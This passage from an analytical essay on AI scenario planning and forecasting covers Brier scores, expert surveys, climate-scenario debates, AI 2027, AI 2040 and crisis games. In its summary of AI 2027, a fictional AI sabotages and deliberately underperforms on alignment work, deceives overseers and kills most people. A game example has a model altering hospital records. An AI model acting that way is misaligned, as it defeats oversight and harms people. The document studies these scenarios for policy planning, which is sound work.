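Planners have a partial answer, because the steps in a good scenario aren't independent. If the first step has a 90% chance and makes each of the other nine 97% likely, the whole story has a 68% chance. A plan can also be useful when the story is wrong in its details. A government that had prepared for Losing Control in 2028 would still benefit if something similar happened in 2030. Planners therefore need the probability of any future close enough to require the same response, which can be much higher than the probability of the story as written. But somebody still has to estimate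 that probability, and how plausible the story feels is a poor guide to it.

### How forecasters keep score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), a research group that works with Tetlock, reports that superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3% chance and subject experts had given it 8.6%. The superforecasters' Brier score on the question is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84. Someone who had said 50% would have scored 0.25.

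One terrible score doesn't show that a forecaster is bad, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. An average over hundreds of questions is much more informative. Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect to score 0.21 by saying so, and worse scores of 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

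Some forecasters add up the squared differences for both "yes" and "no", which doubles the score, so readers need to check which version a source uses. Treasurers Roundtable's *Strategic Foresight* (2021) gives 0.25 as the average for the top 2% in the first year of a tournament and calls it significantly better than chance. That makes sense only on the doubled scale, where someone who always answered 50% would score 0.5.

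### From a scenario to a decision

An accurate forecast can still be useless to a minister. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help them judge whether their own choices would change it. They recommend conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if something else happens.

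The country with the reporting duty could ask forecasters for the chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 with and without the duty. Suppose they answer 6% with it and 8% without, and that such an accident would cost £10 billion. The duty would then reduce the expected loss by 2% of £10 billion, or £200 million, which the finance ministry can compare with the cost of running the duty. The stress test in the grid only rated the duty "acceptable" or "good".

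The condition can also be a scenario or a signpost. METR (2025), which evaluates AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI equalled top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Rapid Boom and Losing Control simply assumed that automation would speed up research.

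Conditional forecasts have two weaknesses that ordinary ones don't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that people who ask what will happen if the Democrats win an election usually want to know what a Democratic victory would cause. A conditional forecast may not answer that question. If voters tend to turn to the opposition when a recession is coming, an opposition victory may predict a recession without causing one. The other weakness is that nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition comes true. If AI progress turns out to be moderate, every forecast conditional on slow or rapid progress goes unscored, which leaves the forecaster in much the same position as the scenario writer.

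### What forecasters have said about AI

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the first large attempt to use these methods on the risks from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters and gave them 172 questions. Convergence Analysis cites this tournament, in which months of debate hardly brought the two groups closer. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. These estimates predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of how hard it is to reach agreement than of the current risk.

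The Institute now surveys a standing panel about once a month. For a separate Institute study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026 how likely three AI scenarios were. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives each group's average probabilities. The superforecasters' moderate figure was calculated from their other two.

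| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The groups are closer than the tournament would suggest, but they were answering an easier question about a nearer date. Karger and colleagues also asked how each scenario would affect the American economy. The median economist expected growth in the late 2040s to be 2.5% a year overall, and 3.5% if AI progress was rapid. If these figures were averages, the 14% chance of rapid progress would imply growth of about 2.3% across the other two scenarios, because 0.14 × 3.5 + 0.86 × 2.3 is roughly 2.5. A treasury that saw only the overall figure would learn almost nothing about the rapid scenario, in which economists thought growth could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 7% and expected the share of adults in the labour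 force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. This supports the planners' argument that a single forecast can hide the future that most needs preparation.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from very capable AI, and less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. The OECD's four scenarios and Korinek's three vary the speed of AI progress. A finance ministry that wanted its scenarios to cover what economists disagree about would also vary the economic effect.

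In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel made conditional forecasts of both harms and benefits from AI. The figures below are the median expert's answers, from the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

| Outcome | If progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
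| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 | 95 |

Unlike a set of stories, these forecasts let a minister see that the experts associate rapid progress with an extra eight percentage points of catastrophic risk this century, and with more than a million fewer deaths a year from three diseases. But slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily remove all eight points, because progress may be rapid in worlds where governments have also failed to regulate, and some of the extra risk would then come from that failure.

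The panel's dates are also easy to misread. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039. The definition of AGI was also demanding, requiring AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost.

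An early check suggests the panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In a survey that opened in April 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours at the time. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for one new model, with more than seven months of the year left.

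### The planners' reply

Planners can object to using probabilities for advanced AI without rejecting them for every subject. As Convergence Analysis pointed out, forecasters of advanced AI have no reference class, or group of similar past cases, to start from, and they disagree about the nearest substitute. One might choose electricity, which took decades to change the economy, while another chooses the evolution of human intelligence.

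The superforecasters' record also comes mostly from questions about the near future. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. That is impressive, but it gives little reason to trust anyone's probability estimates for 2100.

The answers also change with the wording. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of this 69-year gap may reflect the time firms need to adopt the technology, but different framings of the same definition can also move the date by 10 to 15 years. An earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey, published in 2023, found a far larger gap.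 The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered with a percentage, which is 750,000 times the median of 1 in 15 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X", with the odds of events like a lightning strike for comparison.

Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to use forecasts of AGI to structure scenarios. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. This is sensible when preparation is cheap, but ministries can't prepare equally for every war they can imagine, so they still have to decide which deserve the most money.

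Forecasters can also reply that disagreement matters only when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold for a decision, as in the regret example. If an extra safety programme were worth its cost at any extinction risk above 0.1%, both groups in the tournament should support it. The wording effects are harder to dismiss. A change of format can multiply the answer by hundreds of thousands, so most people probably don't have a probability in mind until somebody asks for one. Practised forecasters may do better, but their skill on other subjects doesn't prove it.

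### When a set of scenarios can carry probabilities

Some of the dispute is about arithmetic. The probabilities of a scenario set can add up to 100% only if the scenarios exclude one another and cover everything that could happen. The UK Government doesn't claim this for its five 2026 scenarios, and the world in 2030 may not resemble any of them. Dividing 100% among the five would leave nothing for other futures. An official could still say that Slow Burn was twice as likely as Take-Off, or give the five a combined chance of 30% and leave 70% for everything else.

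Karger and colleagues avoided the problem by asking which of their three scenarios would best match the world in 2030. Every future has a closest match, so the probabilities can add up to 100%, and the researchers checked that they did. But each scenario then covers a very wide range of outcomes. "Slow" has to include a future in which AI stops improving altogether, and "rapid" has to include superintelligence. A government therefore can't use the 14% to work out how likely superintelligence is by 2030.

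Another solution is to divide a measurable quantity into ranges. Planners could ask for the chance that, in 2030, the longest software task AI can reliably complete takes a person less than a day, between a day and a month, or more than a month. The probability would apply to the whole range, and planners could write a story for each one as an example of how the world might get there. The two-axis grid nearly works like this already. Its four cells don't overlap, and they would cover every possibility if the planners hadn't left out the years between 2029 and 2035.

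### The climate precedent

Climate researchers have argued over the same question since at least 2001. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in four families. Their writers called them equally sound and gave no probabilities. When the panel ran a selection of them through climate models, the projected warming by 2100 ranged from 1.4 to 5.8°C.

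The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is "dangerous" climate change?* (2001). He argued that policymakers needed to know whether warming of 5.8°C was a serious prospect or a remote one, and that if the experts refused to say, people who knew less would supply their own odds. He also calculated how often warming would pass a dangerous level, treating scenarios and climate models as equally likely, and found that the answer depended heavily on which ones he included.

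Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied the same year in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies. Nobody can rerun a century of population growth, politics and invention to see how often emissions triple. They feared that Schneider's approach would replace real uncertainty with spurious expert opinion.

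Schneider's prediction came true almost at once. In the summer of 2001, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a probability range for warming, assuming that the scenarios were equally likely. Scenarios can be "equally sound" without being equally likely. One family contained 17 of the 40 scenarios and another only six, so equal weights made the first family almost three times as likely as the second, merely because modelling teams had written more versions of it.

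A clearer example is RCP8.5, the highest-emission pathway of four that researchers introduced in 2011. An overview by Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues warned that the pathways weren't forecasts. Even so, many studies and news reports described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", as though the world was heading there without new policies. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading* (2020). The pathway required coal use to grow fivefold by 2100, and they asked researchers to label it an unlikely worst case. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues answered the same year, in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of the pathway. Both could be right, because a pathway can match emissions for its first 15 years and still be a poor guide to the second half of the century.

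Schneider was right that people need odds to make decisions, and that when experts don't provide any, people treat scenarios as equally likely or take the most alarming one as the default. Grübler and Nakićenović were right that no record of past cases could supply the odds. An official probability from 2001 might also have been badly wrong, since few experts then expected solar power to become as cheap as it did. Even a rough label would have helped, though. If RCP8.5's developers had labelled it from the start as a high-end case that they thought unlikely, others would have found it harder to call it "business as usual". Publishers of AI scenarios could easily do the same, for example by saying which scenarios they included mainly as a warning.

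### Signposts as forecast questions

Peter Scoblic and Tetlock think planners and forecasters need each other. They are quoted in Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) as saying that scenarios often give "too panoramic a view of the future to be useful", while forecasts give "too narrow a glimpse". In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), they propose writing scenarios first, then choosing signposts for each one and turning them into questions for forecasters. Each question must pass a clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what the words meant. In an example from the Treasurers Roundtable slides, "Will I fall in love?" fails the test, and "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes.

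The country could apply this to its grid by asking, "Before the end of 2027, will a leading AI company publicly withdraw a model because it behaved worse in use than in safety tests?" Suppose planners put the chance of a withdrawal at 60% if the world is heading for Losing Control, 30% for Faulty Tools and 10% for each of the two futures in which alignment is tractable. Suppose also that they initially give each of these four futures a 25% probability, ignoring any others for simplicity. The overall chance of a withdrawal is then the average of 60%, 30%, 10% and 10%, or 27.5%. If a withdrawal happens, the probability of Losing Control rises from 25% to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 55%. If none happens, it falls to 14%.

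Planners may not have to wait for the result. If forecasters who had never seen the grid put the chance at 45%, that would suggest giving more weight to Losing Control or Faulty Tools. A question can't help if its answer would be the same in all four scenarios, however important the question sounds. One question can distinguish the scenarios only roughly, so Scoblic and Tetlock recommend clusters of questions.

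Until recently, this would have been expensive. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer. AI systems now forecast about as well for far less money. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) abandoned his view of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and Hindustan Times reports that other AI systems came second and fifth. A government could therefore keep odds on hundreds of signposts and update them daily. But AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The experts consulted for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI systems were still behind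 the top superforecasters on conditional questions. For now, it seems reasonable to use AI forecasts for the signposts and have people judge how likely each signpost is under each scenario.

### What would settle the dispute

Outcomes over the next few years will settle some of this dispute. The panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 can soon be scored, and the three-scenario odds can be compared with the state of AI in 2030. If the forecasts prove well calibrated several years ahead, planners will find it harder to argue that AI cannot be forecast. Their case will be stronger if experts and superforecasters keep being surprised, as they were by the mathematics result. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues ranked validating forecasts among the field's highest priorities in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), and six years later Sarma and colleagues still find too few resolved forecasts to judge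 calibration.

Forecasters' scores on short-term questions won't show who is right about extinction or superintelligence. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project in 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute helped people who were worried about AI and people who weren't to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Even the best questions would have closed only a small part of the gap, because the two groups disagreed mostly about what happens after 2030.

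Accuracy also matters only if somebody acts on it. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study that found American policymakers essentially ignored the forecasts from the government's own tournaments. Wack had the same problem with his scenarios at Shell. The most direct test would therefore compare decisions. Researchers could give some teams of officials a scenario set, others the same set with odds and signpost questions, and the rest only the forecasts. Each team would write down what it would do and when it would change course, and researchers could later compare how the plans fared. Tetlock has already run experiments on how scenario exercises affect people's judgement, but this comparison would also show whether the odds lead to better plans.

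## One detailed path: AI 2027 and AI 2040

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small group that describes one future at a time in detail, with dates. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), AI far surpasses people at every cognitive task by December 2027. The story then has two endings, and in one of them AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The chance that events unfold exactly as written is close to zero. Kokotajlo, the lead author, accepts that a full story will get many things wrong but thinks *AI 2027* was still worth writing.

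### What the detail is for

Kokotajlo recommended such stories as a complement to ordinary forecasts in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. One benefit is that the writer has to answer questions nobody has asked yet. In an earlier story, which he was writing in 2021, huge numbers of people were talking to chatbots, so he had to decide what the chatbots would say when asked if they were conscious. He guessed that companies would first train them to deny having feelings and later allow more nuanced answers. He now considers that guess partly right.

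Writing out each step can also show that a reasonable-sounding outcome needs an event the writer can't explain, or that a crazy-sounding one needs only ordinary steps. Eli Lifland, another author, told Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the team tried to write a happy ending in which governments slowed AI for long enough to solve alignment with time to spare. He said they couldn't find a version that seemed realistic, because the race between America and China left too little time. Planners who wrote "governments agree to pause" as one of four short scenarios might never have noticed this problem. The team's failure doesn't prove that a long pause is impossible, since they may have missed a plausible story.

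Kokotajlo also thinks abstract terms make people talk past each other. Two people may both expect a "fast takeoff", meaning a quick move from human-level AI to superintelligence, when one means days and the other means years. If each writes a story with dates, they can see where they disagree. Dates also let other people check the story afterwards.

### Writing forwards

British officials and CFG first chose a combination of outcomes, then wrote a story that led to it. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) instead builds its story forward from 2022. Kokotajlo wrote a history of that year, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. He complained that most stories start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, although real events have no planned ending. He kept steps that seemed implausible when he couldn't think of better ones.

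If the writer picks the most likely event at every step, however, the whole story becomes too calm. Lifland gives the example of a very strange event with a 3% chance of happening each month. The writer would leave it out every month, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52%. *AI 2027* tries to include a realistic number of surprises, even though each one is unlikely, and Lifland thinks it should have included more.

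Work on *AI 2027* took more than a year. The authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a situation in assigned roles, and received comments from over 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

The AI 2027 team also published forecasts of computing power, security, timelines, takeoff and the goals AI might have. Lifland says that only some of these forecasts produced the story. The team finished much of the computing forecast early and copied its numbers into the text. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later and mainly explained what the team already thought. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when they started. It had moved later by the time they published, but they kept 2027 because moving the story to 2028 or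 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. That is understandable for a story of this length, but it makes the supporting models weaker evidence for the date than they appear to be.

### From coding assistants to a vote

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. *AI 2027* measures this speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

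| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, good at well-defined coding problems | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, nearly equal to the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than any human programmer | 4 |
| June 2027 | Improved Agent-3, running as hundreds of thousands of copies | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human AI researcher | About 50 |

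Overall progress speeds up by less than the multipliers in the table, because better algorithms account for only about half of it. The other half comes from more computing power, which AI doesn't speed up in the story. With a multiplier of 10, overall progress is therefore about (10 + 1) ÷ 2, or 5.5 times the normal rate.

In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, which leaves China's leading company only a few months behind. By September, OpenBrain's safety team suspects that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work. When they add random noise to its internal processing, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as though it had been putting some of its ability into doing them badly. An employee leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to slow down.

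If the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. The successor helps negotiate a false peace with China's AI, which is also misaligned, and oversees a huge expansion of robot factories. Once it no longer needs people, it kills nearly all of them with a biological weapon. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer kind of AI and aligns it just in time, though a small group of people may end up with most of the power.

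The authors thought the race ending was more likely. According to Lifland, they added the other ending partly to show which decisions separate success from failure and to avoid seeming more certain than they were. Even in the race ending, some details are much less certain than they sound. Lifland puts the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, and he recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals the story assigns to its AI.

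### How the predictions have fared

The 2021 essay is the best argument for the method because its predictions have had the most time to be tested. The table compares some of them with what happened, mostly using Kokotajlo and Collier's judgments from June 2026.

| Prediction in 2021 | Result |
|---|---|
| By 2023, chatbots earn enough to repay their training costs within about a year | Broadly right |
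| By 2024, America and China fight over chips with export controls | Right, but the controls began in 2022 |
| By 2024, new factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong: the factories were late and the shortage got worse |
| In 2025, developers care more about letting models work for longer than about making them bigger | Broadly right |
| In 2025, AI learns to be an agent by playing games such as Diplomacy | Right about agents, wrong about how they learned |
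| By 2026, AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into separate territories | Mostly wrong |

Kokotajlo was more accurate about the technology than about its effect on society. A government that had prepared for his story would have been ready for AI assistants but might have spent a lot of money preparing for a divided internet. He says that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. In the essay, he challenged future critics to find a story written in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate, which is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks his errors show bad judgement. But people still read the essay largely because it did well, and they may have forgotten other detailed stories that did badly. One success therefore can't show how reliable the method is.

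*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a self-assessment from February 2026 by two of the scenario's authors, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, including that coding agents would arrive and that personal assistants would not catch on. A clear exception was the gap between the leading American companies, which was at most two months rather than the predicted three to nine.

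In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives 32 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 65% of that pace, it would take 49 months and arrive in May 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future, and after adjusting for this they get a date of mid-2030.

The 65% average gives equal weight to each category of prediction. Counting the 15 individual predictions equally gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%, mainly because seven of them are about computing power. A study by METR later suggested that AI had been helping programmers less in early 2025 than AI 2027 had assumed. AI Futures Project argues that this makes the grade for the prediction about programmers unfairly harsh, since AI may have improved as much as expected, but from a lower base.

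Independent grading is scarce. The AI Digest, which Lifland co-founded, ran a forecasting survey that partly tracks the worldview behind *AI 2027*. Epoch AI analyzed the results with the AI Digest and Kokotajlo's group in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. In March 2026, a reader of the group's blog asked GPT 5.4 Pro to update the grade and got 70%, but that is hardly an independent measurement.

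An outside critic who writes as titotal objected to the timelines model's assumption that each doubling in the length of task AI can complete might take less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 40 months, so AI could complete tasks of any length by then, whether it started at one minute or one hour. The assumption isn't absurd, because a person who can manage a one-year project can often manage a two-year one. But it determines most of the model's result, which depends very little on how good AI is today. Lifland accepted some of titotal's points about the model but rejected the broader claim that this kind of work has little value. The authors pushed the model's median back by a year and a half in July 2025 and corrected a mistaken graph that December.

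None of this tests the part of *AI 2027* that made it famous. The authors based 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends and warned that their uncertainty increased greatly after that. *AI 2027* allows a year to get from near-human research engineers to superintelligence, but the authors thought it could plausibly take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. The claims about AI's hidden goals are even harder to grade, because an AI that behaves well in tests is consistent with both endings. If the story is also right about 2026, readers should trust the authors' sense of the trend more, but they would still have little evidence about what goals Agent-4 would have.

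### Does one story narrow people's thinking?

Critics worry that readers of a single vivid story will anchor on it and stop considering other futures. The authors tried to prevent this by including a second ending, inviting people to branch off wherever they disagreed, and offering thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios. Some people submitted alternatives, but Lifland was disappointed not to see more good ones, given how much attention *AI 2027* received. This partly supports the critics, since an invitation to write other futures doesn't help readers who have only seen this one.

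Many people also took the title as a firm prediction. The authors replied that 2027 was their mode, the most likely year, and that their medians were later. They added a note to the website in November 2025 to explain the distinction. The median can be years later than the mode. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the total chance doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2029. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and later moved to about 2030, while Lifland's moved to about 2035. The distinction is correct, but people who put a year in a title should expect readers to remember it.

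A more serious objection is that a story about a race may encourage one. If the first company to automate research gains an enormous advantage, investors have a reason to give it more money and governments have a reason to protect it from regulation. The best reply is that racing leads to disaster in the story, and AI 2027 states a preference for the slowdown. However, OpenBrain can slow down only because it is a few months ahead of China. An official who wanted to race could accept the whole story and conclude that America needs a longer lead.

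### Forecasts that change what they forecast

This problem is called reflexivity. A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the chance of the event it predicts. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. A flood warning can lead a town to build a wall that prevents the flood.

Suppose the chance of an uncontrolled AI race is 40% if nobody publishes a forecast. Suppose also each percentage point in a famous forecast adds 0.3 points to the real chance, because each country prepares for the other to race. If the forecaster publishes 40%, the real chance rises to 52%, so the forecast is too low. Only a forecast of about 57% stays accurate after publication, because 40 + 0.3 × 57 is about 57. If each point instead lowered the chance by 0.3 points, because people responded by taking precautions, the accurate forecast would be about 31%.

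Nobody knows which of these is closer to the effect of *AI 2027*. It had millions of readers, including US Vice President Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, but that doesn't show how they responded. Reflexivity also makes the story harder to grade. If governments slowed AI down because *AI 2027* frightened them, its predictions would look too fast, so its success would lower its score for accuracy. A set of scenarios can influence people too, but it gives them less reason to treat one future as inevitable.

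### Working backwards from a wanted future

If forecasts influence the future, planners may prefer to start from the future they want. The Canadian energy researcher John Robinson introduced the term "backcasting" for this approach in 1982. Energy companies were forecasting ever-growing demand and building power stations to meet it, which then gave them a reason to sell more electricity. Robinson wanted analysts to set out a desirable energy system, describe the present one, and work out what would have to change to get from the present system to the desired one. They would then check whether the path was feasible and revise the goal if it wasn't.

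The country with the income-support policy could use backcasting to find out when to begin. Suppose it wants the payments to work reliably by January 2032. If building the system takes three years, work has to start by January 2029. If passing the law takes another 18 months, the government has to introduce the bill by July 2027, a deadline it wouldn't get from a forecast of unemployment in 2032.

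Planners can combine backcasting with a scenario set. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026) describes plans for a workshop in Washington that July, with people from unions, companies and civil society. The participants would imagine living in a slow and a fast version of 2030, based partly on the OECD's scenarios, and then ask what to start doing in 2026 to improve either outcome.

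### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group published a normative scenario of its own. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". The authors expect that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in about 2030, and describe how governments could delay it by a decade:

- **2028.** AI becomes the central issue in the American presidential election.
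- **2029.** America and China agree to control AI development jointly.
- **2030 to 2035.** They let AI reach the level of top human experts but no higher.
- **2035 to 2040.** They hold it there while researchers improve alignment, and then allow superintelligence.

In this scenario, the economy still roughly doubles every year during the delay, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work.

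*AI 2040* differs from Robinson's method because the team wrote most of it forwards. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the team's rule in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The American government always makes wise choices, while every other country acts in its own interest and cheats when it benefits from doing so. For the good ending of *AI 2027*, the team predicted what governments would do and hoped that alignment would turn out to be manageable. The team had previously been unable to write a realistic long slowdown, and did so in *AI 2040* by assuming a better American government.

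The plan depends on an agreement between America and China that neither can secretly break. Only a few companies design or manufacture advanced AI chips, so the two countries could require those companies to sell only to licensed buyers and could send inspectors to check. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both countries can monitor. The authors estimate that this would account for 98.5% of the chips. They think China would agree because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie.

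The missing 1.5% helps explain why the plan ends in 2040. The authors calculate that a secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips would need more than ten years to reach a dangerous level. Better chips and algorithms would also gradually let smaller groups build dangerous AI. Arms agreements rarely last, and Alexander points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. A much longer pause might therefore collapse before anyone had used the time well.

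Readers have mainly doubted the politics. One commenter on the announcement objected that *AI 2040* assumes American leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by 2028. The commenter thought a government that did so would probably take over the AI companies, a possibility missing from the story. In *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, another reader doubted that something so far from policymakers' usual concerns would persuade them. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wanted more about what to do if AI's ability to improve itself stalls. Semafor reports criticism from people who want faster progress and reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

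Alexander replies that *AI 2040* sets a minimum standard. When a politician proposes banning data centres or removing safety rules to beat China, voters can ask where the proposal leads and whether that is better than Plan A. This is a good use for a normative scenario, even if the plan never happens. But his reply doesn't answer the objection about takeover of the companies, because a plan that leaves out a likely response by its main actor may not be achievable even with wise leaders.

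The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technology, offers two hopeful futures for 2035 in *AI Pathways* (2025). In one, countries avoid building autonomous AGI and instead build powerful AI tools that people control. In the other, they spread power among many groups and put defensive technologies first. *AI 2040* treats superintelligence as something to delay until it is safe, while *AI Pathways* uses its first future to explore how much people could gain without it. *AI Pathways* gives readers a choice of goals, but less detail on how rival governments would enforce an agreement.

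### Testing the reporting duty again

A single detailed scenario can reveal policy flaws that a varied set of scenarios does not. The reporting duty did well in all four stories of the original grid. It applies before and after a large training run, but in *AI 2027* OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day and never really finishes training it, so there is no clear "before" or "after". OpenBrain has also promised to show new models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only public releases as deployment, so British officials know nothing about the most important systems, which the company uses internally. A minister who had read this could require monthly reports that cover internal systems.

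The same minister couldn't use *AI 2027* to choose between policies. It has no ending in which progress stalls or alignment is easy, so, unlike the earlier regret table, it can't show what the country would lose by preparing only for a race. *AI 2040* is even less useful to a mid-sized country, because it leaves nearly all the important decisions to Washington and Beijing.

Writing several paths in this much detail would solve part of the problem, but *AI 2027* took over a year and *AI 2040* took most of another. Four such futures might take the same group four years, and the first would be out of date before the last was ready. A government would probably do better to choose its policies using a small, varied set of futures, then write out one or two of the most dangerous month by month to see where the policies fail.

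## Crisis games played on AI scenarios

In a crisis game, a minister gets a short briefing with many of the facts missing and has to recommend a response before the session ends, while colleagues argue for other options. Reading a scenario such as *AI 2027* doesn't require a decision. Designers of these games expect the pressure to show which legal powers, facts and plans a government lacks. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) links the games to the nuclear war games of the 1960s and to Herman Kahn's work at RAND.

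Suppose the country with the reporting duty plays such a game. The players hear that an AI model used by forty hospitals has started to alter patients' records. The regulator has the developer's safety tests, which are seven months old and found nothing wrong. The health minister wants to switch the model off and asks who can order it. The government had added a power to halt training runs, but this model finished training long ago, and nobody at the table knows whether the hospitals could work without it. The stress test rated the reporting duty "good" in the Losing Control scenario because it might give an early warning, but nobody had asked what the government would do in the hours after a warning.

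### The "Day After" format

RAND first used the name "The Day After" for exercises about the spread of nuclear weapons. It then applied the format to attacks on computer networks. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a game about a conflict between Iran and the United States. RAND ran the game six times between January and June 1995 and revised it along the way. RAND's current series, Infinite Potential, is about AGI.

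*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how these games work. A game takes two hours and usually has 10 to 16 players, who don't have to prepare. It is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and anything the scenario doesn't mention stays as it is today. Some groups play the cabinet-level officials who advise the American president on national security, while others speak from their own experience.

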